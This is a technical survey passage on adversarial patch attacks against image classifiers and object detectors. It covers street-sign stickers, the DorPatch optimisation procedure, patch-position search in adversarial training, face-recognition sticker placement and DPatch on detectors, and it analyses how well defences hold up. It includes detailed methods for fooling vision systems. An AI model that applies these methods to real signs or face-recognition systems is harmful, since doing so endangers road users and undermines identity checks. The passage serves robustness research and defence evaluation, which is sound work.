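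Other results on undefended networks suggest that the layout matters. Eykholt and colleagues also tried graffiti-shaped stickers, which succeeded in 66.7% of laboratory positions, compared with 100% for the black and white ones. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) reports that one or two plain black or white stickers, with no optimised pixels, made LISA-CNN misclassify street signs once the attacker had searched for the right place. The same coordinates worked on every sign tested.

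The original stickers also appear to be a fragile attack. He, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested them against PatchCleanser, a defence that covers parts of an image and compares the resulting predictions. The stickers failed, even though they may be too spread out for one small cover to hide them all. He and colleagues attribute this to the cover spoiling the stickers' combined effect. A network can therefore withstand these stickers and still fail against other scattered patches. *DorPatch*, the attack they developed, optimises the layout of the pieces along with their pixels, so that the pieces keep working when some of them are hidden.

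The simulation also does not show how well the training would work on real signs. Wu and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on robustness to physical attacks, since real stickers must also work after printing and from different viewpoints. This is a reasonable view if a photograph of a sign with stickers differs from a clean photograph only inside the mask. But Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*, point out that lighting, curved surfaces and blur also change the image, and that a defence tuned to clean simulations may do worse on real photographs.

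Zhao and Stamm put stickers on six real road signs and photographed 90 attacks, all of which fooled LISA-CNN. They did not test rectangle-trained networks, but they tested two existing defences built to find and suppress a single patch. One, which detects regions to which the prediction is unusually sensitive, restored the correct class in 22% of cases. The other, which smooths areas with sharp changes in brightness, restored it in none. Zhao and Stamm explain that plain stickers lack the dense texture of an adversarial patch and work together with the rest of the sign. Rectangle training does not rely on finding the patch, so it may avoid this failure.

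## Scattered patches against classifiers trained on a rectangle

In the stop-sign test, the stickers stayed in positions where an undefended network had been weak. DorPatch, an attack that He and colleagues published in 2024, lets the attacker choose a layout that targets the defended network itself. The networks they attacked included a ResNet-110, a 110-layer image classifier that Wu and colleagues had trained against single rectangular patches. It lost almost all its accuracy, but the experiment does not show how much of the loss came from scattering the patch.

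### How DorPatch chooses its pieces

DorPatch builds the patched image with the usual formula, x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · d, but the attacker optimises the mask m as well as the content d. With full knowledge of the network's weights, the attacker solves

minimise over m and d: L_adv + λ₁ · L_group + λ₂ · L_density + λ₃ · L_structure

while keeping the total difference between x′ and x below a limit ε. The λs set how much each term counts. L_adv is Carlini and Wagner's loss, which falls as the correct class loses its lead over the others. The remaining terms shape the patch.

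L_group is a penalty that favors changing pixels in clusters over changing scattered ones. The attacker divides the image into a grid of small squares, called groups, takes the square root of the sum of the squared mask values in each group, and adds up the results. With groups of 2 × 2 pixels, a mask that fills one group has a penalty of √4 = 2, while a mask that takes one pixel from each of four groups has a penalty of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.

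Minimizing L_density spreads the pieces out. L_density is the standard deviation of the number of patch pixels across 64 equal regions of the image, so it is zero when every region holds the same number and grows as the pieces crowd together.

The patch tolerates losing pieces because of how the attacker computes the loss. At every step, the attacker makes 128 copies of the patched image, blanks out a randomly placed square covering 1.5% to 12% of each copy, and optimises the patch on all the copies together. A patch that depends on one particular piece scores badly because some copies lack that piece. He et al. call this image dropout and designed it to beat defences that cover parts of an image. If any wrong class will do, the attacker first optimises without a target class, then targets the wrong class that the network most often predicts for the blanked copies for the rest of the run.

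L_structure and the limit ε are both meant to make the patch hard to notice. L_structure is small where a pixel resembles its neighbours or matches at least one of them (as along an edge), or where the original image is already busy. Both restrict the attacker, so they can't make the best available attack stronger.

A mask of zeros and ones provides no gradient, so in the first stage the attacker lets each mask value vary between 0 and 1, as if the patch were partly transparent. They optimise L_adv alone until the attack succeeds, then add the other loss terms. They then multiply λ₁ by 1.2 while the attack keeps succeeding and divide it by 1.3 when it fails, which concentrates the patch in fewer groups. At the end of the stage, they keep the groups with the highest total mask values, up to the patch budget. In the second stage, they fix this mask and optimise only the patch's content. Each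 stage runs for up to 5,000 steps.

The gradient covers every position at once, so this method avoids trying billions of layouts one by one. It is not guaranteed to find the best layout, because the attacker ranks groups by their weight in a partly transparent patch, and a set of groups that works well there may work less well once the pieces are opaque.

### The test on a rectangle-trained network

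He and colleagues ran the attack on the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR10. They used the ResNet-110 from Wu and colleagues' released code, whose accompanying notes recommend it as a baseline against "any patch attacks". It had been trained with an 11 × 11 rectangle, which covers 121 of the 1,024 pixels, or about 12%.

They also attacked a WRN-28-4, a network with 28 wider layers. Its developers had trained it on faint changes to the whole image, up to 8 levels per pixel on the 0–255 scale. For comparison, He and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained network of each type. Each attack used 1,000 random test images that the network classified correctly without a patch, so the robust accuracy below is a share of those images, not of the whole test set.

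| Network in the CIFAR10 tests by He and colleagues | 1.5% budget | 3% budget | 6% budget | 12% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, ordinary training | 11.9% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-110, trained on 11 × 11 rectangles | 64.7% | 29.6% | 7.0% | 0.9% |
| WRN-28-4, ordinary training | 10.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| WRN-28-4, trained on faint changes | 70.7% | 57.3% | 31.4% | 13.0% |

Rectangle training helped most against the smallest patches, raising robust accuracy by 53 percentage points at a budget of 1.5%, or about 15 pixels. The gain shrank to 27 points at 3% and 6 points at 6%. At 12%, the area of the training rectangle, the rectangle-trained network classified nine of the 1,000 images correctly and the ordinary network classified four, a difference that could be due to chance.

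The attacker needed between two and four times as many pixels to do similar damage to the trained network as to the ordinary one. The trained network's accuracy was 7.0% at a budget of 6%, between the ordinary network's 11.9% at 1.5% and 2.3% at 3%.

He and colleagues describe both kinds of training as mismatched to their attack. They conclude that such training helps somewhat, especially at low budgets, but that a larger budget still defeats it. They do not claim that scattering alone explains the result.

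It is also unclear how finely the attack divided the patch. The paper's general settings use groups of 7 × 7 pixels, which suits 224 × 224 photographs, where one group covers 0.1% of the image. On a CIFAR10 image, one such group covers 4.8%, more than the whole budget at 1.5% or 3%. If the attack had rounded both budgets up to one group, the two attacks would have been identical. But the trained network's accuracy differs by 35 points between them, so the groups must have been smaller.

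They may have enlarged the images to 224 × 224 before attacking, though they do not say so. Each group would then correspond to a single original pixel. This matters because 61 separate pixels and 15 squares of 2 × 2 use nearly the same 6% budget but are quite different attacks. Only the 61-pixel attack resembles the sparse-pixel attacks that Botocan and colleagues ran on undefended models.

### Did scattering cause the collapse?

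Scattered patches are an obvious candidate for defeating these classifiers, because most scattered layouts were not used in training. If 61 pixels are spread evenly over the image, an 11 × 11 window contains about seven of them, so the training doesn't directly limit how much the other 54 can add to the attack.

Scattering also leaves the network less undisturbed image to work with. An 11 × 11 patch always leaves an intact strip at least 11 pixels wide along the full height of a CIFAR10 image. If the attacker instead changes 64 pixels (6.25% of the image), one in each 4 × 4 block, every 7 × 7 window contains at least one changed pixel. A network that learned to rely on whatever part of the image the rectangle left alone would no longer find a large clean area. However, nobody has shown that the ResNet-110 learned to do this, and DorPatch's masks may be spread less evenly.

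The other possible explanation is the strength of the attack. Wu and colleagues used 30 or 50 optimisation steps per patch in their main experiments, while DorPatch uses up to 10,000 steps with 128 blanked copies per step, a total of up to 1.28 million copies for one image. DorPatch also adjusts the layout by gradient instead of choosing it with a plain grey rectangle. A network could withstand the weaker search and fail under the stronger one even if the attacker kept all the pixels together.

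When Rao and colleagues ran a single-patch attack for a thousand steps instead of ten, the robust error of one of their patch-trained networks more than tripled. In the stop-sign test, extra steps did little further damage, but the stickers could not move and the networks had only 16 types of sign to learn.

To tell the two explanations apart, we need the robust accuracy of the same ResNet-110 under an equally strong attack with one patch, which He and colleagues do not report. Wu and colleagues published experiments on faces and traffic signs, and their release notes list models and data for those two tasks but no accuracy for the CIFAR10 network. So the sharp fall in the table could come entirely from scattering, entirely from a stronger search, or from both.

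Rao and colleagues' network allows a rough comparison. It classified 42.8% of images correctly under a thousand-step attack with one 8 × 8 patch covering 6.25% of the image. The ResNet-110 classified 7.0% correctly under DorPatch with a 6% budget, even though its test images excluded those it misclassified without a patch. This difference suggests that scattering matters, but the evidence is weak. Rao and colleagues trained a much smaller network from scratch with a different recipe, so the gap may reflect better training.

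### Single and scattered patches on networks without patch training

He and colleagues compared single and scattered patches at equal budgets on other networks. These were ResNets trained on images with random squares blanked out (cutout), but not on adversarial patches. The single-patch attacks were LaVAN (Karmon and colleagues), with the patch fixed at a random position, and LOAP (Rao and colleagues), which moves the patch. The scattered attacks were DorPatch and RP2, the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues.

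| Robust accuracy on CIFAR10, no patch training, tests by He and colleagues | 3% budget | 6% budget | 12% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaVAN, one patch, fixed position | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| LOAP, one patch, moving | 5.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| RP2, scattered | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DorPatch, scattered and inconspicuous | 7.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A single patch covering 3% of the image already defeated these networks on about 95% of images. That left little for scattering to improve, so these networks are a poor test of its effect. RP2 at 3% did reduce robust accuracy to 0.0%, as it did on ImageNet and CIFAR100, where robust accuracy under LOAP was 4.7% and 2.3%, respectively. An attacker who may scatter the patch therefore has a small but consistent advantage.

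DorPatch was slightly weaker than the single patches on CIFAR10 at 3%, despite its more elaborate search. This is probably because it has to stay hard to see and work when part of the image is missing, while RP2 and the single-patch attacks can use glaring colours. The same restrictions presumably weakened it against the rectangle-trained ResNet-110 too, since He and colleagues do not mention lifting them for that test. A scattered attack that ignored appearance might therefore have reduced the accuracy below the 29.6% and 7.0% in the earlier table.

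In the DorPatch ablation on ImageNet at a 3% budget, removing L_density raised robust accuracy without a masking defence from 4.4% to 4.7%, and removing image dropout also gave 4.7%. With 1,000 images, a 0.3-point change is well within chance. Neither part of the attack was therefore needed against a network that classifies the whole image. The ablation did not include the rectangle-trained network, so it does not show whether deliberate spreading helps once a network has learned to resist one compact patch.

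### Why training on faint changes held up better

The WRN-28-4 trained on faint changes did better than the rectangle-trained ResNet-110 at every budget, scoring 57.3% against 29.6% at the 3% budget. This reverses the stop-sign result, where rectangle training did far better. At first sight, it suggests that training on changes to the whole image protects better against scattered patches than training on a rectangle.

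The restrictions on DorPatch's content may explain part of the reversal. He et al. describe their digital patches as nearly invisible and compare them to attacks that change every pixel a little. Training on faint changes prepares a network for small changes anywhere in the image, so it may work better against a faint scattered patch than against bold stickers. The stop-sign attack had no such limit on its content.

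However, the limit on content cannot explain why the rectangle-trained network failed, because its training allowed nearly arbitrary pixels inside the rectangle, including faint ones. DorPatch added a choice of layouts and a longer search.

The networks also have different architectures, and each was tested only on images it classified correctly without a patch, so the test sets differed. The two ordinarily trained versions were about equally weak, but the architectures may still gain unequally from adversarial training. The WRN-28-4 came from Hydra, a project on pruning robust networks, whose developers used their own training procedure. A fair comparison of the two kinds of training would apply both to the same architecture and report accuracy on clean images, since a network can become more robust by becoming less accurate on them.

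### Other tests with several patches

Later work has used several patches at once, but mostly to test defences other than patch adversarial training. Byrd Victorica and colleagues measured the strength of their attacks on undefended models. They could paste several copies of a universal patch into an image without further optimisation because the patch had been optimised at random positions. The same patch would be easy to run on an adversarially trained network, but a universal patch would be a weak test of that network's robustness.

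*Filtered-ViT* (2025) tests its own defence against several LaVAN patches. It uses LaVAN partly because a patch covering 1% of an image can reliably cause a misclassification, and partly because the attacker can place several patches away from the main object. Several patches of 1% each are a severe test for a defence, but adding patches of a fixed size also increases the total adversarial area, so the test measures the combined effect of more area and more positions.

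A single patch is still the usual assumption. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which defends classifiers that assign several labels to one image, focuses on one patch because earlier work often does. It also notes that a patch attack is a special case of an ℓ0 attack, in which the attacker may change a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image.

A network that withstood the strongest possible ℓ0 attack on 61 pixels would also withstand every patch layout with the same pixel budget. If the attack succeeded, we would not know whether patches large enough to print could also fool the network. A sparse-pixel attack on the rectangle-trained ResNet-110 would therefore be informative mainly if the network survived it.

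### How to isolate the effect of scattering

He and colleagues already had most of the tools to measure how much the scattered layout mattered. Running LOAP and RP2 on the rectangle-trained ResNet-110, with the 10,000 steps they gave these attacks elsewhere, would have provided a good first estimate. If, at a 6% budget, LOAP left the network at 60% accuracy and RP2 left it at 7%, most of the collapse would come from the layout. If LOAP also left it at 7%, the network would have been weak against single patches all along, and scattering would be irrelevant to its failure.

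A cleaner experiment would change only the distance between the pieces. It would arrange four 4 × 4 squares in a two-by-two block, with a gap of g pixels between neighbours. With g = 0 they form one 8 × 8 patch. The arrangement measures 8 + g pixels on each side, so the 11 × 11 training rectangle covers it only when g is 3 or less. The budget stays at 64 pixels and the number of pieces at four, so any change in robust accuracy comes from the gap.

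The attacker should optimise the content from scratch at every gap, with the same number of steps and random starts, and without the terms that make a patch inconspicuous or tolerant to blanking. The compact block can take 625 positions in a CIFAR10 image, but only 169 with a gap of 12. A tester could allow the same number of positions at each gap, to avoid giving the compact patch an advantage unrelated to the training.

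The results would be easiest to interpret when compared with those of an ordinarily trained ResNet-110 under the same attack. If both networks lost accuracy at the same rate as the gap g grew, spreading the patches out would make the attack stronger on any network. If only the rectangle-trained network lost accuracy, and lost most of it once g passed 3, its robustness would be tied to the layouts it saw in training. If its accuracy stayed low at every gap, that would suggest weak training, while accuracy that stayed high would show that its robustness carries over to spread-out patches.

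The number of pieces is a separate variable, which the attacker could test by dividing the same 64 pixels into one, four, sixteen and sixty-four squares that move freely. The search becomes harder with each division, so he should start each search from the best layout found with fewer pieces and keep that layout if he finds nothing better. The attack with more pieces then never scores worse than the attack with fewer.

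## Patch positions a classifier did not see in training

A scattered patch differs from the training rectangle in several ways at once. Moving a single patch of the training size changes only its position, which makes it a simpler test of how far patch training carries over. A position can be unfamiliar to a classifier in three ways:

- An absent position is one where the training attack never puts a patch, although a real attacker could. The training objective sets no limit on the loss there.
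- An undersampled position does occur in training, but the training attack rarely tries it on the images where it would do the most damage.
- A forbidden position is one that the researchers rule out for both the training attack and the test attack, usually because a patch there would hide the object. The measured robust error does not cover it.

The experiments of Rao and colleagues on CIFAR10 and on German traffic signs involve all three.

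### Six networks against four attacks

They trained six networks on each dataset. One trained without patches, and another trained on unoptimised 8 × 8 squares of random pixels at random positions. The other four trained on adversarial patches of the same size. One of these always had the patch three pixels from the top and left edges, and another had it at a random position. The last two used the position search, one trying a random direction at each step and the other trying all four. Each adversarial patch was optimised for 25 steps in a single attempt.

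The test attacks used the same four ways of choosing a position but far more computation. Each ran 30 times with 100 steps and three times with 1,000 steps, and an image counts towards the robust error if the network misclassified it in any of the 33 attempts. The attacker optimised new pixels in each attempt, so the results do not depend on whether a patch made for one position still works at another. Rao and colleagues tested on 1,000 CIFAR10 images and 1,273 images of traffic signs from 43 classes. Without patches, the networks misclassified 8.7% to 10.1% of CIFAR10 images and 2.0% to 2.7% of signs.

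The table gives the robust error under three of the attacks. The attack that tries one direction per step gave nearly the same results as the one that tries all four.

| Training patches | CIFAR10, fixed corner | CIFAR10, random position | CIFAR10, position search | Signs, fixed corner | Signs, random position | Signs, position search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 12.5% | 95.4% | 98.8% |
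| Random pixels, random position | 94.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 6.7% | 69.2% | 79.9% |
| Adversarial, fixed corner | 63.4% | 82.1% | 85.1% | 3.0% | 85.6% | 93.9% |
| Adversarial, random position | 51.0% | 60.9% | 63.3% | 3.4% | 11.3% | 16.4% |
| Adversarial, one direction per step | 40.4% | 54.2% | 62.8% | 3.1% | 7.6% | 10.4% |
| Adversarial, four directions per step | 27.9% | 39.6% | 45.1% | 3.3% | 7.4% | 10.6% |

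### Training at a single position

On traffic signs, training with patches in one corner gave almost no protection elsewhere. The network's robust error was 3.0% at the training position, 85.6% at random positions and 93.9% when the attacker searched for a position. A network trained only on patches of random pixels did better away from the corner, with errors of 69.2% at random positions and 79.9% when the attacker searched. Rao and colleagues suggest that a patch's position may matter more than its content for robustness.

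The 3.0% also makes the training look more successful than it was. Even the network without patch training misclassified only 12.5% of signs when the patch was in that corner, compared with 95.4% at random positions. Signs usually fill the middle of the picture, so a patch near the corner probably covers mostly background. Because the training patches caused few errors even without patch training, the network had little to learn from them.

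The 85.6% is the share of images fooled within 33 attempts, not the share of positions where the patch works. The fixed attack makes all 33 attempts at one position, while the random attack can try a new position each time. If every attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of success, 33 attempts would fool 85.6% of images. The trained network may therefore resist patches at most positions and still fail against an attacker who can try many of them.

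More of the protection carried over on CIFAR10. The fixed-corner network had a robust error of 63.4% at its training position, 82.1% at random positions and 85.1% under position search. The network without patch training failed on practically every image, so the training lowered the error by about 37 points at the corner and 18 points at random positions. Half of the gain remained at random positions, possibly because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. Random pixels did almost nothing for CIFAR10, so content clearly mattered.

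Even in its own corner, the fixed-corner network was less robust than the network trained with full position search, with an error of 63.4% against 27.9%. Rao and colleagues do not explain this. The fixed-corner network may have learned to resist short attacks in particular. The stronger attack raised its error in the corner fivefold, from 12.7% with 50 steps and three attempts to 63.4%, while the error of the network trained with full search rose from 11.1% to 27.9%. Part of the fixed-corner network's weakness at positions it did not see in training is therefore a general weakness that the short attack did not reveal.

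### Average damage and worst damage

Training with patches at random positions eventually uses every permitted position. Over 200 passes through the 50,000 CIFAR10 training images, with patches on half of each batch, training uses about five million patched images. If all 336 permitted positions are equally likely, each comes up about 15,000 times. But each image gets only about 100 patches, so about three quarters of the positions never come up for that image.

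The objective differs too. Let P be the set of permitted positions and L(p, d) the loss on an image with content d at position p. Random placement trains the network to lower

average over p in P of [ max over d of L(p, d) ]

while position search aims at

max over p in P of [ max over d of L(p, d) ]

Suppose the loss is 0.01 at 335 patch positions and 5 at the remaining one, where the network gives the correct class a probability below 1%. The average loss is about 0.025, so training at random positions is likely to change the network little, even though an attacker who finds the bad position succeeds.

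A patch can fool a classifier much more often when it is placed at the most damaging position in each image than when it is placed at random. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* reports that a ready-made patch covering 5% of the image fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 39% of images when placed at random. For 84% of images, at least one position fooled the model.

In Rao and colleagues' tests, searching for a position raised the error of the network trained at random positions from 60.9% to 63.3% on CIFAR10 and from 11.3% to 16.4% on signs. These increases are small partly because the random attack already keeps the best of 33 attempts. With only three attempts of 50 steps on CIFAR10, searching raised the error from 16.8% to 25.7%. They also mapped where the patches ended up. A patch could fool the networks without adversarial training from nearly every permitted position,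 but it had to move to particular places to fool the adversarially trained ones. The mapped attacks used 1,000 restarts of only ten steps each, so a longer attack would probably find more weak places.

A test that places patches at random measures something closer to average accuracy across positions than to accuracy at the worst one. *Vax-a-Net* (Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, 2020) trained ImageNet classifiers on patches from a generator network. The patches could appear anywhere, cover 1% to 25% of the image and be rotated by up to 45 degrees. In the test, the attacker optimised universal patches against the defended network and pasted them at random positions. With patches covering 10% of the image, a defended VGG-19 classified 41.0% of images correctly, compared with 4.1% for the undefended network. Gittings and colleagues did not hold back any positions from training or search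 for the worst ones, so 41.0% is probably well above the network's accuracy against an attacker who chooses the position.

### Optimising the pixels or the position

Searching for a position takes extra passes through the network, which a defender could use to optimise the pixels instead. Rao and colleagues therefore also compared training attacks that each used 50 forward passes per patch. The table gives the robust error of the networks trained with these attacks, and of those from the main experiment, when the attacker searches in all four directions.

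| Training attack | Pixel steps | Forward passes | CIFAR10 | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random position | 25 | 25 | 63.3% | 16.4% |
| Random position | 50 | 50 | 35.7% | 20.0% |
| One direction per step | 25 | 50 | 62.8% | 10.4% |
| Four directions per step | 10 | 50 | 56.5% | 23.2% |
| Four directions per step | 25 | 125 | 45.1% | 10.6% |

On CIFAR10, doubling the number of pixel steps at random positions cut the error from 63.3% to 35.7%, lower than the 45.1% from full position search, which used two and a half times as many forward passes. Using the extra 25 passes to try one direction per step instead barely helped. On signs, more pixel steps did not help, but trying one direction per step lowered the error from 16.4% to 10.4%.

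Choosing where to place training patches probably helps more on signs than on CIFAR10 because positions on signs differ more in how dangerous they are. The sign network without patch training had an error of 12.5% at the fixed corner and 95.4% at random positions, so random placement wastes many training patches on harmless positions. On CIFAR10, the network without patch training failed at nearly every position, so the defender gains more from strengthening the patch than from choosing its position. The search still needs enough pixel steps, since training with ten steps and all four directions did much worse than training with 25 steps on both datasets.

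The comparison also favours random placement because it counts only forward passes, while each pixel step needs a backward pass to compute the gradient. For the same 50 forward passes, random placement used 50 backward passes and the four-direction search used ten. Rao and colleagues did not report a network trained with both 50 pixel steps and position search, which might have beaten the other two. They expect better search methods to be more competitive, since theirs looks only two pixels ahead.

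### Patches over the centre

None of these attacks touched the central 10 × 10 pixels. This excludes 46% of the positions an 8 × 8 patch could take, so neither the 45.1% on CIFAR10 nor the 10.6% on signs is a worst case over the whole image.

A patch over the object is often more damaging than one beside it. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi used a second network to find the object and placed the patch there. This raised the attack's success rate on ResNet-50 from 39% at random positions to 46%. On a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on faint changes, the rate rose from 36% to 39%. Using patches that covered 2% of the image, Li and Ji found a larger difference on undefended face networks. Their generator tended to put patches near the eyes, nose or mouth. Its success rate was 76.4%, but this fell to 58.8% when they placed its patches at random.

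*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) tested patches on German traffic signs and found that the attack worked best when the patch covered the regions that most influenced the network's prediction. Placing the patch at the centre of the image gave mixed results.

None of these comparisons included a network trained on patches, so they do not show how Rao and colleagues' networks would do. A patch over the centre could fool such a network because training never covered that position, or because the patch hides what the network needs to recognise the object. To separate the two, a tester could attack at the central positions and then paste plain grey squares at the same places. If adversarial patches caused an error of 35% and grey squares 30%, most of the damage would come from hiding the object. If the grey squares caused only 10%, most of it would come from the patch's content.

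Keeping training patches out of the centre is not always necessary. Wu and colleagues let their training rectangle go anywhere in the image, although their sign classifiers lost some accuracy on clean images. Gittings and colleagues also trained on patches anywhere in the image, and the clean accuracy of one of their networks, Inception-ResNet-v2, rose from 78.8% to 80.3%. The same approach might reduce accuracy more in Rao and colleagues' setting, because Gittings and colleagues used ImageNet photographs, which are much larger than Rao and colleagues' 32 × 32 images, and universal patches, which are weaker than patches made for one image.

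### Training on a distribution of positions

A defender can also try to train on many damaging positions for each image. *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches* (Wei, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) does this for face recognition with an attack called DOPatch. The attacker uses a sticker with a fixed picture, such as a cartoon, and chooses only its position and rotation.

They began by trying a sticker at every point of a grid on 100 faces. The positions that fooled a network formed clusters, and the clusters largely overlapped between networks trained with different loss functions. They therefore trained a second network that takes a face and returns a probability distribution over positions and rotations. The distribution is a mixture of five bell curves (Gaussians), so it can cover several clusters at once. With θ standing for a position and rotation, p for the distribution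 and L(θ) for the face network's loss with the sticker at θ, the second network learns to maximise

average over θ drawn from p of [ L(θ) − λ · log p(θ) ]

The first term favours damaging positions. The second is larger when the distribution is spread out, which keeps the distribution from shrinking to a single point. Wei and colleagues set λ to 0.1.

Adversarial training updates the two networks in turn. The first update adjusts the distribution of sticker positions to do more damage to the current face network. The second trains the face network on clean faces together with faces that have stickers at positions drawn from that distribution. This addresses undersampling because the training patches concentrate on positions that are damaging for the particular face but still vary between draws.

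Wei and colleagues tested the method on two face-recognition networks, FaceNet and ArcFace, with photographs from a collection covering 5,749 people. Two of the four attacks were their own. DOP-LOA searches for one position near the centre of the learned distribution, and DOP-DTA adjusts the distribution to the network under attack. The other two, RHDE and Li and Ji's generator (GDPA), were not part of the new training. RHDE looks for a good place for an existing sticker using only the network's outputs. Wei and colleagues restricted GDPA to choosing a position for a fixed picture. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on FaceNet.

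| Training of FaceNet | RHDE | GDPA | DOP-LOA | DOP-DTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.2% | 53.0% | 84.3% | 83.0% |
| Stickers at random positions | 21.2% | 19.9% | 59.4% | 31.4% |
| Li and Ji's adversarial training | 11.4% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 15.4% |
| Samples from the learned distribution | 4.5% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 6.0% |

RHDE is the most useful test because neither kind of adversarial training used it. It succeeded on 4.5% of faces after training on the learned distribution and on 11.4% after Li and Ji's training, which uses one position per image at a time. (Wei and colleagues give 5.6% for the learned distribution in their text, which matches their result for a mixture of 15 curves.) RHDE succeeded on 12.9% of faces when the distribution had one curve and on 4.8% when it had three, so covering several clusters seems to account for much of the gain.

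The new training was not best in every test, since DOP-LOA succeeded slightly less often after Li and Ji's training. On ArcFace, RHDE succeeded on 43.7% of faces after ordinary training, 18.8% after Li and Ji's training and 7.8% after the new training. Training with stickers at random positions, a simpler method than Li and Ji's, lowered RHDE's success rate to 12.8%.

These figures show that the defence holds up against other ways of searching for a position, but not that it holds up at positions absent from training. Wei and colleagues did not keep any part of the face out of training and then attack there. They did forbid stickers on the facial features, so that a face with a sticker would still pass a check that a live person is in front of the camera. Li and Ji's generator and Wu and colleagues' rectangles tended to target those regions.

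The fixed picture also makes the defence easier, because a network can learn to disregard a particular sticker wherever it appears. Wei and colleagues do not report attacking the trained networks with a new sticker or with optimised pixels, so their results can't be compared with the robust errors of Rao and colleagues, whose attacker changes both the content and the position. The abstract of the journal version, *Distributionally Location-Aware Transferable Adversarial Patches for Facial Images* (Wei, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), covers the attacks but not the training method.

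A fixed sticker allows a more thorough test than an optimised patch because the attacker chooses only its position and angle. Wei and colleagues could repeat their grid search on the trained networks and count the positions on each face where the attack still succeeds. This would show whether the training removed the weak regions or only made them harder for the four attacks to find.

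## How patches off the object mislead detectors

A classifier gives one label to a whole image, so a patch anywhere in the image can compete with the evidence for that label. A patch on a wall can also keep a detector from finding a car across the street, even though the detector decides about each object separately.

### What counts as off-object

A patch is off-object if it shares no pixel with its target's bounding box. This definition is easy to apply to a patch in the far corner of a photograph, but takes more care in other cases.

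A patch that touches the edge of the bounding box from outside counts as off-object, but moving it one pixel inwards makes it on-object and hardly changes the attack. The box is also only a rough outline of the object. If a person has one arm raised, a patch in the empty corner of their box counts as on-object without covering any of the person.

A patch on another object is still off-object for its target. If a sticker on a truck makes the detector miss a pedestrian beside the truck, the patch is off-object for the pedestrian and on-object for the truck. If the detector also misses the truck, a score averaged over all classes mixes the two effects, so a tester should count missed trucks and missed pedestrians separately.

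Very small objects are the hardest case. Suppose a distant pedestrian measures 10 × 20 pixels and a 100 × 100 patch lies five pixels to the side. The patch is off-object, but it has fifty times the pedestrian's area and the gap is only half the pedestrian's width. Testers should therefore report the gap both in pixels and relative to the object's size.

A paper's description of its attack can also mislead readers about where the patch goes. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduce their attack as a patch placed in the environment, but it is an on-object attack. They put the patch at the centre of each detected object, and in simulated street scenes they attach it to the rear or side panels of trucks.

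### From pixels to boxes

Faster R-CNN and YOLO, two widely used convolutional detectors, reach their lists of boxes in slightly different ways:

1. Convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of features.
2. The detector proposes boxes. In Faster R-CNN, a small network slides over the feature grid, considers nine preset boxes at each position (three sizes in three shapes), and scores how likely each is to contain an object of any kind. YOLO divides the image into cells, and each cell predicts a few boxes directly.
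3. The detector scores the boxes for each class. Faster R-CNN does this in a second stage, which takes only the top-ranked proposals and also adjusts their position and shape. YOLO multiplies the probability that a box contains an object by the probability of each class given that it does.
4. The detector drops boxes whose score is below a threshold, then applies non-maximum suppression.

A distant patch can affect step 2 or step 3 because it can fall within the receptive fields of the features. In YOLO, the outputs that predict a box in the middle of the image depend on pixels from the whole image. Training encourages the network to use the surroundings of an object, called spatial context, because cars tend to be on roads and boats on water.

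The most direct way to hide an object is to lower the score of its true box. Suppose YOLO gives a pedestrian's box a 0.9 probability of containing an object and a 0.8 probability that the object is a person, for a score of 0.72. A patch that cuts the person probability to 0.1 lowers the score to 0.09. With a threshold of 0.5, YOLO then discards the box and misses the pedestrian.

A patch can also lower mAP by adding false boxes, even if the detector still finds every object. Suppose a detector finds the one car in each of ten photographs with a confidence of 0.8, so its average precision for cars is 100%. A patch then produces one false car per photograph with a confidence of 0.9. The ten false boxes rank above the ten real cars, so precision reaches only 10/20 when the last real car is counted. Standard scoring uses, at each level of recall, the best precision at that level or beyond, so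 the average precision falls to 50%.

Attackers also try to make the patch outscore everything else so that the detector drops other objects. Non-maximum suppression can't remove distant objects this way, because it removes only overlapping boxes. In Faster R-CNN, high-scoring proposals around the patch could push the true ones out of the top-ranked group that reaches the second stage. YOLO doesn't filter proposals this way, so a distant patch has to lower the scores of the other boxes as well as raise its own.

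### Patches that attract all the boxes

In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained a universal patch as if it were the only object in the scene. They replaced the image's labels with a false one, a single box around the patch with a class of their choice, and adjusted the patch's pixels until the detector's output matched it. The default patch was a 40 × 40 square in the top-left corner.

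On Pascal VOC, a 20 × 20 patch labelled as a television cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.1% to 1.0%. The drop varied widely with the label, leaving mAP at 0.4% for a cow, about 25% for a bicycle and 33.5% for a boat. Liu and colleagues found that the proposals, normally spread over the image, gathered in the corner where the patch was placed.

These numbers overstate the threat. Lee and Kolter (2019) point out in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* that Liu and colleagues never restricted the patch to legal pixel values, so no printer or screen could reproduce it. The method also allows the patch to overlap an object.

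Lee and Kolter tested both versions of the patch on YOLOv3 with photographs from COCO, which covers 80 kinds of object. They also tried a simpler objective that raises the detector's ordinary loss on the true boxes. The table gives mAP@50 at a very low confidence threshold of 0.001.

| YOLOv3 in the tests by Lee and Kolter | No patch | DPatch | Raising the loss on true boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pixel values, 120 × 120 patch in the corner | 55.4% | 9.2% | 0.25% |
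| Legal pixel values, random position and size | 55.4% | 39.6% | 13.8% |

When limited to valid colours, DPatch lost most of its effectiveness. Lee and Kolter suspect that the single grid cell responsible for the patch dominates DPatch's loss. The detector can then label the patch with high confidence and still find the other objects, as they often observed. This supports the idea that outscoring the true boxes isn't enough if the true boxes' scores stay high.

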